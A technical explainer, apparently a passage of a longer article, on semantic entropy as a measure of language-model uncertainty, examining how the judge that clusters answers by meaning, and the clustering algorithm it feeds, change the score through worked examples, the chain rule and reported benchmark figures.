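# How semantic entropy depends on the judge that decides which answers mean the same

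## What is semantic entropy, and where does the judge come in?

Semantic entropy measures how uncertain a language model is about its answer to a question. To compute it, one asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the entropy (information theory's standard measure of spread) over the groups. The score is near zero when nearly all the answers fall in one group and high when they scatter over many. Questions with high scores tend to be the ones the model gets wrong. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) revised it and tested it more widely.

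Semantic entropy is used to estimate the uncertainty of the generating model, the language model that writes the answers. A judge decides whether two of those answers mean the same thing. The judge is usually a separate model, though a person could do the job. To check whether the score predicts errors, researchers also need a correctness grader, which marks each answer right or wrong against a reference.

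Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, claims that are wrong and also arbitrary, in that a different random seed would have produced a different claim. In their example, a model is asked a medical question about the target of the drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. Asking again exposes this kind of error, but not a mistake that the model learned from its training data and repeats every time, because the answers then agree and the entropy is low.

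### Why entropy over strings comes out too high

A language model writes text in tokens, word-pieces of typically three or four characters, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

$$p(s\mid x)=\prod_i p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

Given a probability for every answer, we can compute the Shannon entropy of the answers, $H=-\sum_s p(s\mid x)\ln p(s\mid x)$. It is zero when one answer is certain and $\ln n$ when $n$ answers are equally likely. Its unit is the nat because the formula uses the natural logarithm.

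This formula counts each phrasing of an answer as a separate outcome, even when several phrasings state the same fact. In image classification, the outcomes do exclude each other, since a picture in class 17 is not also in class 29. But with text, a model that is sure of a fact and spreads its probability over several wordings looks uncertain.

Kuhn and colleagues show the effect with the question "What is the capital of France?" and two imaginary models that each give three answers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

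| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.5 | Paris | Paris |
| Probability 0.4 | Rome | It's Paris |
| Probability 0.1 | London | London |
| Entropy over strings | 0.94 nats | 0.94 nats |
| Entropy over meanings | 0.94 nats | 0.33 nats |

Both models have the same entropy over strings, although the first is uncertain between two cities and the second puts 90% of its probability on one. Counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a single outcome with probability 0.9 lowers the second model's entropy to $-(0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1)$, or 0.33 nats.

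The missing 0.62 nats are the average entropy of the wording once the meaning is fixed. By the chain rule for entropy, adding this average to the entropy over meanings gives the entropy over strings. Within the Paris group, the two phrasings split 5 to 4, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the group comes up 90% of the time, which gives 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62 nats. The average is never negative, so entropy over strings is always at least as large as entropy over meanings. The difference is irrelevant to someone who only wants to know which city the model will name.

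### The definition

Formally, the method needs "means the same as" to be an equivalence relation between answers. It must be reflexive (every answer means the same as itself), symmetric (if A means the same as B, then B means the same as A) and transitive (if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C). Any equivalence relation partitions the answers, which means that each answer belongs to exactly one class. Each class is a cluster and represents one meaning.

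The probability of a cluster $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the strings in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy over clusters:

$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x),\qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\ln p(c\mid x)$$

Nobody can compute the second sum exactly because a language model can produce too many strings. Researchers instead estimate it from a small sample of answers, often ten. The estimator has changed over time, which matters when comparing scores across papers.

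In 2023 Kuhn and colleagues took the average of $-\ln p(C_i\mid x)$ over the observed clusters. As printed, this formula gives a rare meaning the same weight as a common one. Applied to the two Paris clusters it yields 1.20 nats, which is more than the 0.69 that any distribution over two outcomes can have. The 2024 estimator weights each cluster by its probability instead, after rescaling the cluster probabilities so that they sum to one:

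$$\hat P(C_i\mid x)=\frac{p(C_i\mid x)}{\sum_j p(C_j\mid x)},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)\approx-\sum_i\hat P(C_i\mid x)\ln\hat P(C_i\mid x)$$

On the Paris clusters this gives 0.33, as it should. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford research group behind both papers, offers an empirical reason for the switch: the new estimator worked much better, although the two should have the same expected value. (That equality needs an average over samples, in which common meanings recur, rather than an average over distinct clusters.)

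Long answers tend to have lower probabilities than short ones because more factors are multiplied together, so Farquhar and colleagues replace an answer's summed log-probability with its average per token. They concede that this length normalisation has little theoretical backing. The rescaling is also needed because the resulting numbers no longer form a probability distribution, and a cluster's "probability" could otherwise exceed one.

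Dividing by the total also discards information about how much probability the model gives to answers that were not sampled. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about whose coronation a William Walton march was written for. Five sampled answers fall into four clusters with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which leaves 0.2 for unsampled answers. If those four probabilities were halved, unsampled answers would hold 0.6, but the rescaled probabilities would be the same and the semantic entropy would still be 1.07 nats.

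Some commercial models do not provide token probabilities. For these, Farquhar and colleagues introduced discrete semantic entropy, which uses each cluster's share of the samples instead. If nine of ten answers are some form of Paris and one is London, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the score is again 0.33 nats. With ten samples, the discrete version cannot exceed $\ln 10$, about 2.30 nats, however many meanings the model could produce.

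That ceiling is one sign of a wider bias toward low scores. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compares the discrete score from smaller samples with the probability-weighted score from 100 samples, which it treats as the true value. At the usual sample sizes, the discrete score was too low on average, because a meaning that never turns up adds nothing to the sum. With ten samples, the mean squared error ranged from 0.09 for Gemma-3-12B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that come with supporting text, to 2.04 for Mistral 7B on the biomedical questions of BioASQ. The paper corrects for this bias with a method from ecology, which uses the number of species seen exactly once to estimate how many remain unseen. If three of ten answers are each the only one in their cluster, the estimated coverage is 1 − 3/10, or 70%, and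 the entropy estimate goes up accordingly.

This shortfall would exist even with a perfect judge, but the correction also depends on the judge. If the judge wrongly splits one meaning in two, it can leave an answer alone in its group, and the formula would count that answer as evidence of further unseen meanings.

### How answers get into clusters

The definition takes the equivalence relation as given. In practice, Kuhn and colleagues used entailment to decide which answers are equivalent. One text entails another if the truth of the first implies the truth of the second. For example, "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog", but not vice versa. Two answers that entail each other plausibly mean the same thing, and this test is called bidirectional entailment. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling an ordered pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and models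 trained for it existed well before semantic entropy.

The judge needs the question as well as the answers, because entailment has to hold in the context of the question. "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

The clustering algorithm is greedy: it takes the answers in the order in which they came and never revisits a decision.

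1. The first answer opens the first cluster.
2. For the next answer, take the first member of an existing cluster. Ask the judge whether that member entails the new answer, then whether the new answer entails that member.
3. If both verdicts are "entailment", the new answer joins the cluster. Otherwise move on to the next cluster and ask again.
4. If no cluster accepts the answer, it opens a new one. Go back to step 2 until the answers run out.

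Suppose the samples are, in order, "Paris", "It's Paris", "London" and "The capital is Paris". "Paris" starts the first cluster. "It's Paris" passes both tests against "Paris" and joins that cluster. "London" fails and starts a second cluster. "The capital is Paris" is tested only against "Paris", not "It's Paris", because answers are compared only with the first member of a cluster. It passes and joins the first cluster, which now has three answers, while the second has one.

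Checking only one member per cluster saves a good deal of work. Ten answers that all agree need nine comparisons, while ten that all differ need 45, each in two directions. The shortcut assumes transitivity, meaning that a new answer that matches the first member must match the others too. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that a real judge's decisions are not strictly transitive, because it sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, and that the clusters can then depend on the order of the comparisons. They reported no noticeable trouble from this in their experiments.

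### The two usual judges

The older choice is DeBERTa-large, a text classifier smaller than the models whose answers it judges. It is fine-tuned on MNLI, an NLI dataset of human-written sentence pairs. Kuhn and colleagues include the question with each answer, so the input is the question and first answer, a separator, then the question and second answer. The classifier returns one of the three NLI labels. A second pass with the order reversed tests the other direction.

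The alternative is to prompt a general-purpose language model. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for their main experiments. In their prompt, they state the question once, list the two candidate answers, ask whether the first semantically entails the second, and allow only the three NLI labels as a reply. They chose GPT-3.5 because its judgments agreed well with human raters' and led to good detection of confabulations.

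For a separate experiment on biographies, they went back to DeBERTa and loosened the rule, counting two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. So even with the same judge, the rule used to decide sameness from its labels helps determine how finely answers are divided by meaning.

Some recent papers still use DeBERTa to group answers. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues used it in 2026. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses DeBERTa-large with bidirectional entailment for its baseline semantic entropy. It also includes a variant that turns each answer into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and compares these vectors by the angle between them. So a semantic entropy score in a recent paper may not come from answers grouped by a recent language model.

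### How well the score predicts errors

Researchers usually grade uncertainty scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. (Kuhn and colleagues' description swaps right and wrong.) A score that ranks every wrong answer above every right one has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose two wrong answers score 1.1 and 0.7 nats and two right ones score 0.9 and 0.3. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

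AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. A good AUROC is therefore evidence that the score ranks questions usefully, but it doesn't show that 0.33 nats is the correct amount of uncertainty for any one of them.

Kuhn and colleagues ran their main tests on the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an openly available model family from 2022. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.828, against 0.802 for length-normalised entropy over strings. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a supplied passage, the figures were 0.767 and 0.753. These gains are small. According to OATML, bugs in token handling made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

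The same experiments also give results for the number of clusters, which depends only on the judge once the answers have been sampled. On TriviaQA, questions the model got wrong produced 3.89 clusters on average, against 1.89 for those it got right. Counting clusters without using probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.79 there, close to the full method's 0.83. On CoQA the count did less well, with 0.66 against 0.77.

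In the larger 2024 study, Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five datasets: trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. The models answered in full sentences and without supporting passages. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for plain entropy over strings. Asking the generating model whether its own answer was true did about as well as plain entropy (0.698), as did a classifier trained on the model's internal states (0.687). The discrete version of semantic entropy performed similarly to the full one.

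Those models are now old, and later figures tend to be lower. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) retests one of them, Falcon-7B-Instruct, on datasets of the same names. Semantic entropy's AUROC averages 0.74, ranging from 0.665 on SQuAD, the general-knowledge set, to 0.831 on BioASQ, and the discrete version stays within about 0.01 of it on every dataset. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) report a mean of 0.68 for the strongest existing method in their comparison, across 18 pairings of models and datasets, including some with models that can read images. These averages come from different models, questions and graders, so they don't establish a decline, but they suggest that 0.79 is specific to the conditions under which it was measured.

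The correctness grader is easily confused with the judge. In 2023 the grader was a rule about word overlap with the reference answer. In 2024 it was GPT-4, which checked whether the proposed answer meant the same as the expected one, so one language model wrote the answers, another grouped them and a third marked them. In a commentary that accompanied the *Nature* paper, Karin Verspoor objected that "using an LLM to evaluate an LLM-based method does seem circular", as Scimex's *Could AI help us detect when AI is lying?* reported. Her objection has some force because the judge and the grader perform nearly the same task and could make the same mistakes. The judge compares two sampled answers, while the grader compares an answer with a reference.

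### The step that the generating model does not perform

The generating model writes the answers, which are weighted by its token probabilities or by how often they occur. In the standard procedure, a judge separate from the generating model then decides which answers mean the same. The last step, computing the entropy, is just arithmetic.

Hoche and colleagues put this structure into a formula that covers a family of related methods. An operator, which in semantic entropy is the judge, compares every pair of answers and fills a table $S$ with the results. An aggregator $F$ then turns the table into a single uncertainty score, $U=F(S)$. They argue that researchers have put most of their effort into $F$ and have taken the operator from tools built for other purposes.

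The judge's verdicts also cannot be checked against the generating model's output, which contains only strings and probabilities, with no labels for meaning. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) starts from the premise that meanings are unobserved, so their entropy has to be estimated from a fallible judge's verdicts on pairs of answers. In the Paris example, the second model supplied three strings with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, but nothing to show that the first two were the same answer. The judge's decision to group them lowers the score from 0.94 nats to 0.33.

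## How far does the score move when only the grouping changes?

If judges group the same ten answers from a model differently, any difference in the score comes from the judge alone. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) includes an experiment of this kind. It groups one set of texts written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a language model, with bidirectional entailment and with two embedding-based methods, and computes the entropy of the cluster shares each time. The texts are clarifying questions, and the aim is to spot ambiguous inputs, not wrong answers.

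A model is asked ten times where a composer was born. It answers "Vienna" four times, "Vienna, Austria" three times, "Austria" twice and "Salzburg" once. Here are three ways to group the answers, with the discrete semantic entropy for each.

| Grouping | Cluster sizes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Identical strings | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.280 nats |
| Mutual entailment | 7, 2, 1 | 0.802 nats |
| Same country | 10 | 0 nats |

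A judge that requires mutual entailment groups "Vienna" with "Vienna, Austria", unless it considers that "Vienna" could mean Vienna, Virginia. It keeps "Austria" separate because being born in Vienna entails being born in Austria, but not the reverse. A judge that compares only the country puts all three answers in one group.

### The chain rule and the limits it sets

Each cluster in the table lies wholly inside a cluster of the row below. When partitions are nested like this, the chain rule for entropy gives the exact difference between their scores. With $F$ for the finer partition and $C$ for the coarser one,

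$$H(F)=H(C)+\sum_{c\in C}p(c)\,H(F\mid c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the share of answers in the coarse cluster $c$, and $H(F\mid c)$ is the entropy of the finer clusters among those answers. The entropy of the finer partition equals the entropy of the coarser one plus the average entropy inside its clusters.

To see why, take a fine cluster $f$ inside a coarse cluster $c$. Its share of all the answers is $c$'s share times $f$'s share within $c$, or $p(f)=p(c)\,p(f\mid c)$. Taking $-\ln$ of both sides turns the product into a sum, and averaging that sum over the answers gives the two terms of the rule.

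In the Vienna example, the cluster of seven answers contains two strings, and their 4-to-3 split has an entropy of 0.683 nats. That cluster holds 70% of the answers, so grouping by string instead of by meaning adds 0.7 × 0.683 = 0.478 nats, raising the total from 0.802 to 1.280. The other two clusters add nothing because each contains a single string. Grouping by meaning instead of by country raises the entropy from 0 to 0.802.

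One could report all of these steps instead of a single score. *Learning Multiresolution Relevance for Hierarchical Generative Retrieval* (2026) does something similar for search queries, reporting how many nats each finer level of a category tree adds.

An entropy is never negative, so splitting a cluster never lowers the score and merging two clusters never raises it. The size of a merge's effect depends on how many answers it involves. If two clusters have shares $a$ and $b$, merging them lowers the score by

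$$(a+b)\,h\!\left(\frac{a}{a+b}\right),\qquad h(t)=-t\ln t-(1-t)\ln(1-t)$$

The score starts at 0.802 nats. Merging "Austria" into the Vienna cluster lowers it by 0.477, merging "Salzburg" into the Vienna cluster lowers it by 0.301, and merging "Austria" with "Salzburg" lowers it by 0.191. A single merge lowers the score most when two clusters each hold half the answers, in which case it drops from 0.693 to 0.

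Moving one answer out of ten, whether into another cluster or out on its own, can change the score by at most 0.325. But a mistaken verdict rarely affects just one answer. If the judge wrongly accepts "Austria" as a match for "Vienna", it will normally do so for both copies. *Anchor and Check* (2026) also points out that one wrong merge can change the size of several clusters when entropy is computed over ten samples. When the paper replaced exact string matching with a small entailment model on two sets of trivia questions, the AUROC of every method based on agreement between answers fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points. An audit of 200 merged pairs found 8% clearly wrong, but the paper did not test how wrong merges affected each method, so it is unknown how much of the fall they caused.

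The chain rule also gives the range of the score, from 0 with all $M$ answers in one cluster to $\ln M$ (here 2.303 nats) with each in its own. On the Vienna answers, only a judge that separates identical strings could reach that maximum. A judge that always groups identical strings can choose among 15 partitions of the four distinct ones, and none of them scores above 1.280. The generating model's output therefore limits how high the score can go for such a judge, but a lenient enough judge can always bring it to 0 by merging all the answers.

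*HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting errors in answers to questions about images, has a setting that moves the score through this range. One version turns each answer into an embedding and links two answers if their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between their vectors) reaches a threshold, or if one is among the other's nearest neighbours. Answers linked directly or through others form a cluster. Raising the threshold can remove links but not add them, so clusters may split but never join, and by the chain rule the score rises or stays the same. *HEDGE* tunes the threshold to maximise AUROC, which is calculated from labels of right and wrong answers, so the uncertainty measured in a given set of answers depends partly on those labels.

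All of this also holds when token probabilities replace shares, provided the estimator is an entropy. The formula Kuhn and colleagues published in 2023 is an unweighted average over clusters, and it can rise when clusters merge. With three clusters of probability 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, merging the two large ones lowers the entropy from 0.78 to 0.10 nats but raises the 2023 score from 1.78 to 1.97.

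A more practical restriction is that the partitions must be nested. Two judges will often each merge some answers that the other separates, and the chain rule then doesn't determine which judge will give the higher score.

### When the verdicts do not add up to a partition

A judge usually gives verdicts on pairs of answers, and there may be no grouping that matches all of them. Suppose we relax the rule and count two answers as the same whenever they do not contradict each other. "Austria" then counts as the same as both "Vienna" and "Salzburg", but "Vienna" and "Salzburg" contradict each other, so no partition agrees with all three verdicts.

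Even a perfect judge would return this pattern, because compatibility is not transitive. The looser rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies is not transitive either, because each city entails "Austria" and neither contradicts it. The same is true of any rule that counts answers as equivalent when they are "close enough". For example, two embeddings 25 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.91, but a third embedding another 25 degrees in the same direction has a similarity of only 0.64 to the first. With a threshold of 0.9, the second embedding matches both of the others, but the first and third do not match each other.

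If answers A and B entail each other, and B and C do too, then A and C must as well. When a judge's verdicts break this pattern, at least one verdict is wrong.

The greedy algorithm returns clusters in either case, because it compares a new answer only with the first member of each cluster and never notices the conflict. The result then depends on the order of the answers. With "not contradictory" as the rule, the Vienna answers can come out in three ways:

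- If "Vienna" comes first, "Austria" joins it and "Salzburg" stays alone. The clusters have 9 and 1 answers, and the score is 0.325.
- If "Austria" comes first, every other answer is compatible with it. There is one cluster, and the score is 0.
- If "Salzburg" comes first and "Vienna" second, "Vienna" opens a new cluster, and "Austria" joins "Salzburg" because the algorithm tries that cluster first. The clusters have 3 and 7 answers, and the score is 0.611.

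The first answer alone determines the score in this example. "Vienna, Austria" has the same effect as "Vienna", and if "Salzburg" comes first, it doesn't matter which answer comes second. If we shuffle the ten answers at random, the score is 0.325 with probability 70%, 0 with probability 20% and 0.611 with probability 10%. None of this variation reflects the generating model's uncertainty, since the answers are the same each time.

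The change can be much larger. For example, nine of the answers might name different Austrian towns while the tenth is "Austria". If "Austria" comes first, all ten answers form one group and the score is 0. If any town comes first, "Austria" joins that town, the other eight stay separate, and the score is 2.164, close to the maximum for ten samples.

Kuhn and colleagues knew that their judge was not strictly transitive and left better clustering algorithms to future work. They were not worried because the groupings usually looked clear-cut when they inspected them. That is plausible for their data. On CoQA, for instance, ten samples formed only 1.77 clusters on average when the model was wrong and 1.27 when it was right, and a conflict like the one above needs at least three different answers. But they did not report what happens to the score when the order changes.

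The algorithm is still in use. Hoche and colleagues describe the same procedure in 2026, which compares each new answer with the existing clusters. McCabe and colleagues also assign answers greedily, but they require strict entailment in both directions, which removes the conflicts that a looser rule creates by design.

### How often do NLI models break transitivity?

Requiring strict entailment does not remove the conflicts caused by the judge's mistakes. Wu and Last (2025), in *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, measured how often the judgments of four NLI models contradict each other in this way. The four include DeBERTa-large fine-tuned on MNLI, the usual judge in semantic entropy.

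Standard NLI benchmarks pair a premise sentence with a hypothesis sentence. Wu and Last replaced one word in the hypothesis with its antonym, using WordNet, a database of relations between words. For example, "The whole countryside is scattered with small villages" became "... with large villages". An automatic filter then removed most of the sentences that no longer made sense.

The NLI model under test labelled three pairs: premise and hypothesis, hypothesis and altered hypothesis, and premise and altered hypothesis. Wu and Last kept a case only if the model labelled the two hypotheses as entailment in both directions or contradiction in both directions. They then checked the labels against four rules of logic. No human labels were necessary because the test compares the model's labels only with one another.

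The table gives the share of cases in which DeBERTa-large broke each rule, on the three larger benchmarks.

| Premise → hypothesis | Hypothesis ↔ altered | Premise → altered should be | MNLI | SNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | entailment | entailment | 6.00% | 5.55% | 7.97% |
| entailment | contradiction | contradiction | 26.34% | 14.66% | 11.61% |
| neutral | entailment | not contradiction | 2.05% | 1.79% | 8.01% |
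| neutral | contradiction | not entailment | 0.80% | 1.61% | 1.62% |

The first row matters most for bidirectional entailment. Across all four models and these three benchmarks, violation rates for that rule ranged from 5.0% to 19.4%. On a fourth benchmark, ANLI, they ranged from 0% to 50%, but those extremes may come from only a few cases, because ANLI supplied just 801 altered sentences in total, compared with more than 5,000 for each of the others.

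The second row matters for a judge that merges any answers that don't contradict each other. If A entails B and B contradicts C, then A should also contradict C. When the model misses that contradiction, the judge groups A with both B and C but keeps B and C apart. On MNLI, DeBERTa-large missed the contradiction in about a quarter of the cases. These errors add to the conflicts that the merging rule produces even with a perfect judge.

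Neither figure applies directly to semantic entropy. Wu and Last checked entailment only from the premise, whereas the clustering algorithm requires it in both directions. Their sentences are also deliberately hard. But sampled answers to a factual question often differ in one word that matters, as KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D do, so the test may be less artificial for this purpose than it looks.

You also can't tell from a violation which verdict was wrong. In one of Wu and Last's examples, a premise about the sun's heat entails "The human body is warmed by the sun". The model judged this sentence equivalent to "The nonhuman body is warmed by the sun", but labelled the premise and the altered sentence neutral. The equivalence verdict was the mistake, because the model missed the antonym. Wu and Last examined 100 mutual entailments from two of the models and found 20% mislabelled because of double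 negation, fixed phrases and words with several meanings.

A judge could pass the transitivity test and still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that labels every pair of answers equivalent is transitive, but it assigns a semantic entropy of 0 to every question.

### Ways to force a partition

If a judge's verdicts conflict, any grouping must override some of them. The simplest method that does not depend on the order of the answers treats each positive verdict as a link and puts all connected answers in one cluster. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) does this specifically because its judge, a prompted language model, may be intransitive. *HEDGE* does the same with mutual entailment, and adds a contradiction filter to stop antonyms from merging.

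Linking tends to merge answers. In the Vienna example, "Austria" connects the two cities, so the score is 0. Linking can never give a higher score than the greedy algorithm, whatever the order of the answers. Every member of a greedy cluster matches that cluster's first member, so linking keeps them all together. Each linked cluster is therefore made up of one or more whole greedy clusters, and by the chain rule for entropy, merging clusters cannot raise the score.

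The opposite repair requires every pair in a cluster to match. This favours splits, and more than one grouping can satisfy it. "Austria" may join "Vienna" or "Salzburg" but not both, so the score is 0.325 or 0.611, and choosing between them takes a further rule. Grouping only answers that match exactly the same set of answers gives a unique partition instead. Here it produces the same three clusters as mutual entailment, with a score of 0.802.

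How much these repairs matter depends on the kind of error the judge makes. Suppose it gets each pair wrong 5% of the time, independently of the other pairs, and ten differently worded answers all share one meaning. Requiring all 45 pairs to match would keep the answers together only 10% of the time. The greedy algorithm needs nine correct verdicts, so it would keep them together 63% of the time. Linking would almost never split them.

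Now suppose that five answers share one meaning and five share another. There are 25 pairs with one answer from each group, and linking joins the groups if the judge falsely matches any of them. This happens with probability 72% and lowers the score from about 0.693 to 0. Requiring all pairs to match would keep the groups apart unless the judge got all 25 wrong. Real errors are not independent, so the percentages are only illustrative, but they show how a modest error rate per pair can become a large one per question.

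*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) treats the verdicts as a random graph, in which the links are noisy evidence of underlying groups, and applies spectral clustering. This method builds a matrix from the links, uses its eigenvectors to give each answer a position in space, and groups answers whose positions are close. With two clusters, it separates "Salzburg" from the other nine Vienna answers, and the score is 0.325 regardless of the order of the answers.

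The user must choose the number of clusters, $K$, in advance, which caps the score at $\ln K$. It also means that the number of clusters can't be measured from the answers, even though that number alone was a fairly good predictor of errors in Kuhn and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment.

All these repairs still partition the answers. A method can also avoid the conflict by keeping degrees of similarity, as kernel language entropy does (discussed in a later section).

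### When can two scores be compared?

Changing the judge can move the score by different amounts for different questions because, by the chain rule, the change depends on what is inside each cluster. This matters for finding errors because uneven changes can reorder the questions, whereas an equal change to every score would preserve their ranking.

The model answers a second question, about a different composer's birthplace, with "Graz" eight times and "Munich" twice. Graz is in Austria and Munich is in Germany, so the split is 8 to 2 under either of these rules.

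| Grouping | Vienna question | Graz question |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment | 0.802 nats | 0.500 nats |
| Same country | 0 nats | 0.500 nats |

Grouping the answers by mutual entailment makes the Vienna question look more uncertain than the Graz question, and grouping them by country reverses that order. Someone with time to check only the less certain answer would therefore check a different one depending on the judge, although the generating model's output is identical in both rows. Because the order can change, the AUROC can change too.

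Comparing scores between questions requires the same judge, the same rule for turning labels into matches and the same way of resolving conflicts. The number of samples should also be the same, because it sets the maximum score. If two papers grouped answers differently, a score of 0.5 in one and 0.8 in the other is weak evidence of which model was more uncertain.

When several models answer the same question, or one model answers several versions of it, the scores can meet a stricter standard by all using the same mapping from answers to clusters. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, needed a shared mapping because they subtract entropies from one another. They do this to separate the uncertainty that would go away if the user clarified a vague question from the uncertainty that would remain.

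Vashurin and colleagues sample ten answers from each model for each of five clarified versions of a question, which makes 200 answers with four models. They pool the answers and cluster the pool once, using DeBERTa-large and bidirectional entailment. Every model then assigns a probability to every answer in the pool under every clarification, including answers it never produced, because an answer missing from ten samples may still be fairly likely. The resulting distributions differ, but a given answer always belongs to the same cluster. When they later evaluate the models one at a time, they reuse the saved clusters.

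Their decomposition uses another form of the chain rule, $H(Y)=H(Y\mid Z)+I(Y;Z)$, where $Y$ is the meaning of the answer and $Z$ is the clarification. The mutual information, $I(Y;Z)$, is the average drop in entropy from learning which clarification applies. It is guaranteed to be nonnegative only if $Y$ refers to the same set of meanings throughout.

In the Vienna example, clustering each set of answers separately and then all of them together can give a negative mutual information, which is impossible. Suppose the clarification "In which city?" yields "Vienna" five times and "Salzburg" five times, and "In which country?" yields "Austria" ten times. We again merge answers that do not contradict each other. Clustered separately, the two sets have entropies of 0.693 and 0, an average of 0.347. If we then cluster all twenty answers together and "Austria" comes first, they form one cluster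 with an entropy of 0. Subtracting the average from this gives a mutual information of −0.347 nats.

Using one mapping for everything keeps the mutual information from taking an impossible value. If that mapping puts every answer in a single cluster, all the entropies are 0 and so is the mutual information. If "Vienna" had come first in the pool instead, the clusters would have 15 and 5 answers, the pooled entropy would be 0.562, and the mutual information would be 0.562 − 0.347 = 0.216 nats. The result still depends on which answer comes first in the pool.

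## How often do judges and people agree on sameness of meaning?

One way to test a judge is to have a person decide which answers mean the same, then count how often the judge agrees. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues tested DeBERTa this way on answers from the 13-billion-parameter OPT model. They labelled 300 cases by hand for each of two datasets, and DeBERTa matched their labels in 92.7% of the TriviaQA cases. For CoQA, the main text gives 95.5% and the appendix 95.3%. The appendix is probably right, since 286 matches out of 300 is 95.3% and no whole number of matches gives 95.5%.

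These figures hold for answers that make sense. Kuhn and colleagues also tried a high sampling temperature of 1.5, which makes improbable words more likely. Many CoQA answers were then jumbles of words from the passage, and the judge's accuracy on 100 hand-labelled cases was only 61%. This may be partly because it is hard even for a person to say whether two pieces of nonsense mean the same.

Accuracy also depends on how many pairs really match. On CoQA most of them probably do, since ten answers formed fewer than two clusters on average, and a judge that called every pair "same" would score well there. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

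$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

If the judge and the person each say "same" for 90% of pairs, they would agree by chance 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An accuracy of 92.7% would then give a kappa of only 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. If each says "same" half the time, the same accuracy gives a kappa of 0.85. Kuhn and colleagues released their labels but reported only the accuracy.

Farquhar and colleagues compared DeBERTa with prompted language models in 2024. They describe GPT-3.5's agreement with human raters as good and give the figures in the supplement. DeBERTa had slightly lower recall than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, meaning it found fewer of the true matches, so they loosened the matching rule when they used DeBERTa on biographies.

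A judge with low recall makes false splits, which put answers with the same meaning into different clusters. A false merge puts answers with different meanings into the same cluster. *Anchor and Check* audited only pairs that the judge had merged, and found 8% of them clearly wrong. The audit could therefore detect false merges, but not how many true matches the judge missed.

### From pairs to clusters

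Errors on pairs add up when the judge groups ten answers. Suppose all ten share one meaning, and the judge recognises a true match 92.7% of the time, independently for each pair. The greedy algorithm then keeps them in one cluster only if all nine verdicts are correct, which has a probability of 0.927⁹, or 0.51. In about half of such cases, the judge would split one meaning into two or more. Usually it would separate one answer from the other nine, which raises semantic entropy from 0 to 0.325 nats.

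The 51% figure is only an illustration. With 300 cases, the 92.7% has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, which alone could put the result from 38% to 67%.

A bigger problem is that 92.7% is the judge's overall accuracy, not the rate at which it recognises true matches. It means 22 errors in 300 pairs. If 240 of those pairs matched and all 22 errors were missed matches, the judge recognised 91% of the true matches, and ten answers with one meaning would stay together 42% of the time. If all 22 were false merges, the judge recognised every true match and would never split such a group, but it merged 37% of the 60 pairs that differed. Both judges would have the same accuracy, but the first would tend to raise semantic entropy and the second would tend to lower it.

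Real errors are also correlated. If the first answer is oddly worded, the judge may reject all nine comparisons with it for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the nine verdicts are either all right or all wrong, the cluster stays whole 92.7% of the time instead of 51%. Repeated answers have a similar effect, because a judge that matches one copy of "Paris" will match the next.

Kuhn and colleagues' cluster counts suggest that assuming independent errors overestimates how often the judge separates answers with the same meaning. If the judge recognised 95.3% of true matches and its errors were independent, it would miss at least one of nine matches 35% of the time, so ten answers with one meaning would form at least 1.35 clusters on average. On the CoQA questions that the 30-billion-parameter model got right, the judge found only 1.27 clusters on average, and some of the extra clusters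 must have reflected real differences in meaning. Either the judge recognised more than 95.3% of true matches, or its errors tended to occur together.

### Comparing whole partitions

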